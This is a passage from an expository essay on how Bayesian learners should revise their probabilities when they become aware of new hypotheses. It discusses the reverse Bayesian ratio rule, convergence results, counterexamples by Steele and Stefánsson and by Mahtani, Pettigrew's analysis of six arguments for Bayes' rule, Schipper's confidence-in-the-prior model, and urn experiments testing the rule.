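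Suppose their health inspector, whose five dishes all tested positive for salmonella, originally thought a hygiene violation was as likely as not. She then adds the hypothesis that her testing kit is contaminated and gives it a prior of 1%. The five results were certain if the kit was contaminated but had only a 0.03% chance even if there was a violation, so the probability that the kit is contaminated rises to 98%. Adding this hypothesis doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of a violation and good hygiene.

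The 98% depends on a prior that the inspector chose after seeing the results. With a prior of one in 10,000, the probability that the kit was contaminated would have been only 38%. Critics also object that this method counts the evidence twice, because the same tests prompted the hypothesis and then supported it.

### Whether an open-minded learner reaches the truth

A Bayesian learner's predictions converge to the truth if her prior includes it, but by Putnam's theorem no computable learner can include every computable truth from the start. That is a reason to let learners add hypotheses later. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, asked whether such a learner is still sure to converge once she has added the true hypothesis.

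She is if there is a limit on how many new hypotheses will arrive, because after the last one she is an ordinary Bayesian with the truth among her hypotheses.

The learner may not converge if false hypotheses keep arriving forever. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and she already has this hypothesis. Every so often, a new hypothesis arrives on which the next toss is certain to be tails. The silent version lets her give each one any probability, say 20%. The next toss usually refutes it, but each time one arrives, her probability for tails is at least 20% instead of the correct 10%, so her predictions never settle down.

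Making newcomers account for the old evidence doesn't prevent this, because a hypothesis devised after the fact can fit that evidence perfectly. The true hypothesis gives any particular sequence of 90 heads and 10 tails a probability of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, while a newcomer under which that exact sequence was certain gives it a probability of 1. Even with a prior of 10⁻¹⁵, the newcomer ends up with a probability above 10%. The hybrid version limits the newcomers' priors to what the catch-all holds, but priors this small hardly reduce the catch-all. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that the hybrid can also fail to converge.

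Their remedy is to treat each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the learner did. It then starts with a probability equal to its prior, and all the priors come from a limited reserve of probability. Once someone has stated the true hypothesis, the learner's predictions of the next outcome converge to the true probabilities with probability one, even if false hypotheses keep arriving.

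The remedy removes the advantage that Wenmackers and Romeijn wanted to give new theories. The hypothesis that the inspector's kit is contaminated would start at a probability of 1%, and the five positive tests that made her think of it would not count in its favor. She would need five more positive tests to raise it to 97%. This seems too strict for a single restaurant, but it protects a learner who faces an endless supply of explanations tailored to past data.

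### When a new idea bears on old ones

These convergence results assume the ratio rule, but Steele and Stefánsson argue that rationality doesn't always require it. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. Suppose he gives a probability of 0.8 to an affair and 0.2 to the two being just friends. Someone then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday, and he gives this a probability of 0.5. If they are planning a party, they are just friends, so the probability of friendship rises to 0.6, and that of an affair, which had been four times as likely as friendship, falls to 0.4.

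Defenders of the ratio rule derive it from a more basic principle, that probabilities conditional on the old possibilities should stay fixed. The principle holds here, since an affair is still four times as likely as friendship if there is no party. But the overall ratio must change, because the new possibility is compatible with only one of the two old hypotheses, so the ratio rule does not follow from the principle.

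The rule fails at the same step in Steele and Stefánsson's example from physics. People who became aware of special relativity and accepted it came to favour one of two old answers to the question of whether all observers would measure the same speed for light.

Their third example is a refinement, and it breaks the more basic principle. Suppose the filmgoer thinks a thriller and a comedy equally likely. When she realises that the dialogue may be easy or hard, it also strikes her that the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so she gives easy dialogue a probability of 0.8. She thinks that the film is a thriller with probability 0.7 if the dialogue is easy and 0.2 if it is hard. The overall probability of a thriller is now

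0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6.

The old possibilities still cover everything, so the principle would have kept a thriller at 0.5.

Steele and Stefánsson consider three replies. The first is that "thriller" expresses a different proposition once the filmgoer has thought about dialogue, so the rule doesn't apply to it. But if every new idea changes the old propositions, the rule never applies to anything. The second is that she was careless, because she already knew what the owner was like and should have expected a simple film. They answer that she couldn't have drawn that conclusion before she realised that language was one of the ways a film could be simple. The third divides the change into two steps, a growth in awareness that keeps the ratios and separate learning that alters them. They object that nothing happens to the filmgoer that could count as the second step.

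One proposal is to keep the rule only for pairs of propositions to which the new possibility is evidentially irrelevant. More precisely, the ratio of A's probability to B's stays fixed if the new possibility rules out both, or if their ratio conditional on the new possibility equals their old ratio. This correctly exempts the affair and the friendship from the rule, because a party rules out only one of them.

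### Two cases with the same form

In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) argues that no restriction of this kind can work. In her first case, a guest is staying with Bob, who shares a flat with his landlord. The guest hears singing from the shower and assigns a probability of 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. Because Bob is the only tenant she has in mind, she also assigns 0.5 to "a tenant is singing". Then it occurs to her that the flat may have another tenant.

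The unrestricted rule requires "Bob" and "a tenant" to remain equally likely. Since the other tenant would be a tenant but not Bob, the guest must give the new possibility a probability of zero. Restricting the rule to incompatible propositions gives the same result. "The landlord" and "a tenant" must stay equally likely, at 0.5 each, and "the landlord" and "Bob" must also stay equally likely, which leaves no probability for the other tenant. These ratios can't all stay fixed once "Bob" and "a tenant" no longer cover the same possibilities.

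The restricted rule does better. If another tenant is the singer, then neither the landlord nor Bob is, so only the ratio between their probabilities has to stay fixed. If the guest gives the other tenant a probability of 0.2, the landlord and Bob get 0.4 each, and the probability that a tenant is singing rises to 0.6, which seems reasonable.

Mahtani's second case concerns a fair coin. Someone assigns heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each and believes the tails side always shows a lion. He then becomes aware that some coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads corresponds to the landlord in the first case, tails to a tenant, the lion to Bob, and Stonehenge to the other tenant, so the restricted rule applies to both cases in the same way.

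| New possibility, given 0.2 | Old possibilities | Restricted rule | Sensible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | Landlord, Bob | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| Stonehenge | Heads, lion | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.3 |

A new design on one side doesn't make a fair coin less likely to land heads. The two cases start with the same probabilities and logical relations but have different correct answers, so a rule that uses only those probabilities and relations must get at least one case wrong.

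The difference between them is background knowledge, such as the fact that the coin is fair whatever its design. Mahtani suggests that people already have attitudes towards many possibilities they aren't consciously considering. A guest on her first visit to what looks like shared accommodation would hardly be surprised to meet another tenant, but an old friend who had often stayed there would be astonished. If both had some degree of belief in another tenant all along, ordinary conditioning could explain how new evidence affects them.

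A drawback of this explanation is that it implies many supposed cases of unawareness aren't really unawareness. Mahtani doesn't extend it to radically new concepts. It is hard to see, for example, what attitude a nineteenth-century physicist could have had towards special relativity.

### What the arguments for Bayes' rule support

The arguments for Bayes' rule don't all support the ratio rule. In *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, Pettigrew (2022) worked out what six of these arguments imply when a learner's awareness grows but her evidence doesn't. They support three different norms in that case, even though all six support Bayes' rule when she gets new evidence.

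Two of the arguments compare plans for updating by how well the learner expects each to work, either for making practical decisions or for forming accurate beliefs. When she updates on evidence, each possible world determines what she will learn in it, and so what she would believe if she followed a given plan. But the worlds she can describe don't determine which new ideas will occur to her. She therefore can't calculate how good a plan for responding to new ideas is, and these arguments don't restrict her new probabilities.

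Two more show that she risks an avoidable loss, in money or accuracy, unless her present probabilities are a weighted average of those she might have later. This requirement rules out very little. If she gives 0.5 to the proposition that her friend Jan is on the political left, one new idea may move her to 0.9, as long as some other idea would have moved her to 0.1.

The remaining two select the new probabilities that do best in expectation, calculated using the old ones. By this standard, she should keep her old probabilities in a refinement. In an expansion, the calculation can't be done because the old probabilities don't cover every possibility it requires.

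Pettigrew thinks the answer for refinements is too strict. Suppose someone knows nothing about Jan's politics and assigns a probability of a third each to liberal, centrist and conservative. When she learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals, she gives each of the four positions a quarter. Her probability that Jan is a liberal rises from a third to a half, and Pettigrew finds this reasonable because she would have started with quarters if she had known of all four. A critic can object that subdividing a category doesn't give it more members. Pettigrew answers that political labels have no fixed levels, so nothing makes "liberal" and "conservative" the proper units. That is a fair point, but it means her probabilities depend on how the labels happen to divide people.

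He concludes more broadly that the arguments apply only while the learner still trusts her old probabilities. A new idea can shake that trust, typically when she realises she would have started with different probabilities if she had thought of it earlier. The effect is usually local. For example, discovering a new political position may unsettle her opinions about Jan but not about how many white rhinos are left.

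In an expansion, she also has a practical reason to change her probabilities. With a third each on liberal, centrist and conservative, she would pay £1 for each of three bets, one on each position, that return £3 if Jan holds it. She breaks even if Jan holds one of those positions and loses £3 if Jan is a leftist, which she hadn't considered, so she can lose money but can't win any.

### Giving up the prior

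In *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, Schipper (2025) models a learner who may replace her prior when she becomes aware of something new. She has several candidate priors, gives each a probability that measures her confidence in it, and uses the most probable one.

Suppose she has 90% confidence in a prior that makes rain as likely as not and 10% in one that makes rain twice as likely as no rain. She uses the first. Then it occurs to her that the day might be windy or calm. The ratio rule doesn't say how to divide rain into windy and calm, so each prior has many permissible extensions. If she divides her 90% equally among ten extensions of the first prior, each gets 9%. If she considers only one extension of the second prior, it keeps the full 10% and is now the most probable candidate. She therefore switches to it, and her probability of rain jumps from 1/2 to 2/3. To an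 outsider she has broken the ratio rule, although every extension keeps the ratio of the prior it came from. (The figures that Schipper's preliminary note uses for the second prior's extension don't keep it, but other figures in the same note do, and the argument works with those.)

The switch can happen however small her initial doubt is, as long as she divides her confidence in the favourite finely enough. It requires her to use only the most probable candidate. If she averaged over all of them, her probability of rain would be about 0.52 both before and after. Schipper accepts that picking a single candidate isn't fully Bayesian. He thinks his version may suit transformative ideas, which give people reason to doubt the basis of their earlier beliefs, and that the ordinary ratio rule suits less dramatic discoveries.

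### A test with urns

Becker and colleagues tested whether people follow the ratio rule. In their first experiment, participants watched 20 draws, with replacement, from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190 each. A token was worth €0.05. The experimenters didn't reveal these numbers. They told one group that the urn contained only two prizes and warned another that they might add new ones. They then revealed a second urn with a new prize, which was high for some participants and low for others, and added its contents to the first. Before and after this addition, participants estimated the probability of each prize and named the price at which they would sell the right to a random draw.

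The new balls didn't change the mix of the old ones. If there were 20 new balls, for example, the true probabilities of the two old prizes would fall from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.45 and 0.30, as with h₁ and h₂.

In the second experiment, participants drew marbles from an urn without knowing which colours it contained. They estimated the probability of each colour they had seen and of any colour they hadn't.

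In both experiments, the ratios between the old outcomes did not change systematically after a surprise. This supports the rule as a description of average behavior. The same participants made well-known mistakes in ordinary Bayesian updating. Becker and colleagues found no link between cognitive ability and how participants formed or revised their beliefs.

Participants were less consistent about what they hadn't seen. In the first experiment, both groups on average gave unseen prizes a probability of zero before the surprise, even though one group had been forewarned. Afterwards, the forewarned group allowed for further new prizes. They also asked higher prices for their draws, which suggests that they hoped for a good prize more than they feared a bad one. In the second experiment, participants became less likely to expect a new colour as they drew more marbles, but about a third still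 expected one after 30 draws.

These conditions favour the ratio rule, because the old balls stay in the urn and the new ones carry no information about the proportions of the old ones. Someone who follows the rule here could still reasonably abandon it on hearing about a surprise party. The experiments are evidence that people keep the old ratios when they should, but they don't test what people do when a new possibility gives them reason to change those ratios.

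### A boundary that learners can describe only afterwards

A learner's awareness has a definite boundary only once awareness is defined. In Mahtani's first case, if being aware of a possibility means consciously considering it, the guest was unaware of the other tenant. But if it only means that she would have had an opinion when offered a bet, she may have been aware of the other tenant all along. On either definition, the boundary is specific to her and moves whenever she adds a hypothesis.

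A learner can't identify a particular hypothesis as one she is unaware of, so she can describe the boundary only after she has thought of something beyond it. Until the filmgoer thinks of dramas, "a thriller or a comedy" covers every film she can imagine the cinema showing. Pettigrew notes that this also makes planning difficult, because nobody can ask how she would react to the idea of a second tenant without already having the idea. A learner can reserve some probability for new hypotheses in general, but she can't work out beforehand how a particular one will change the ratios between the probabilities of her existing hypotheses.
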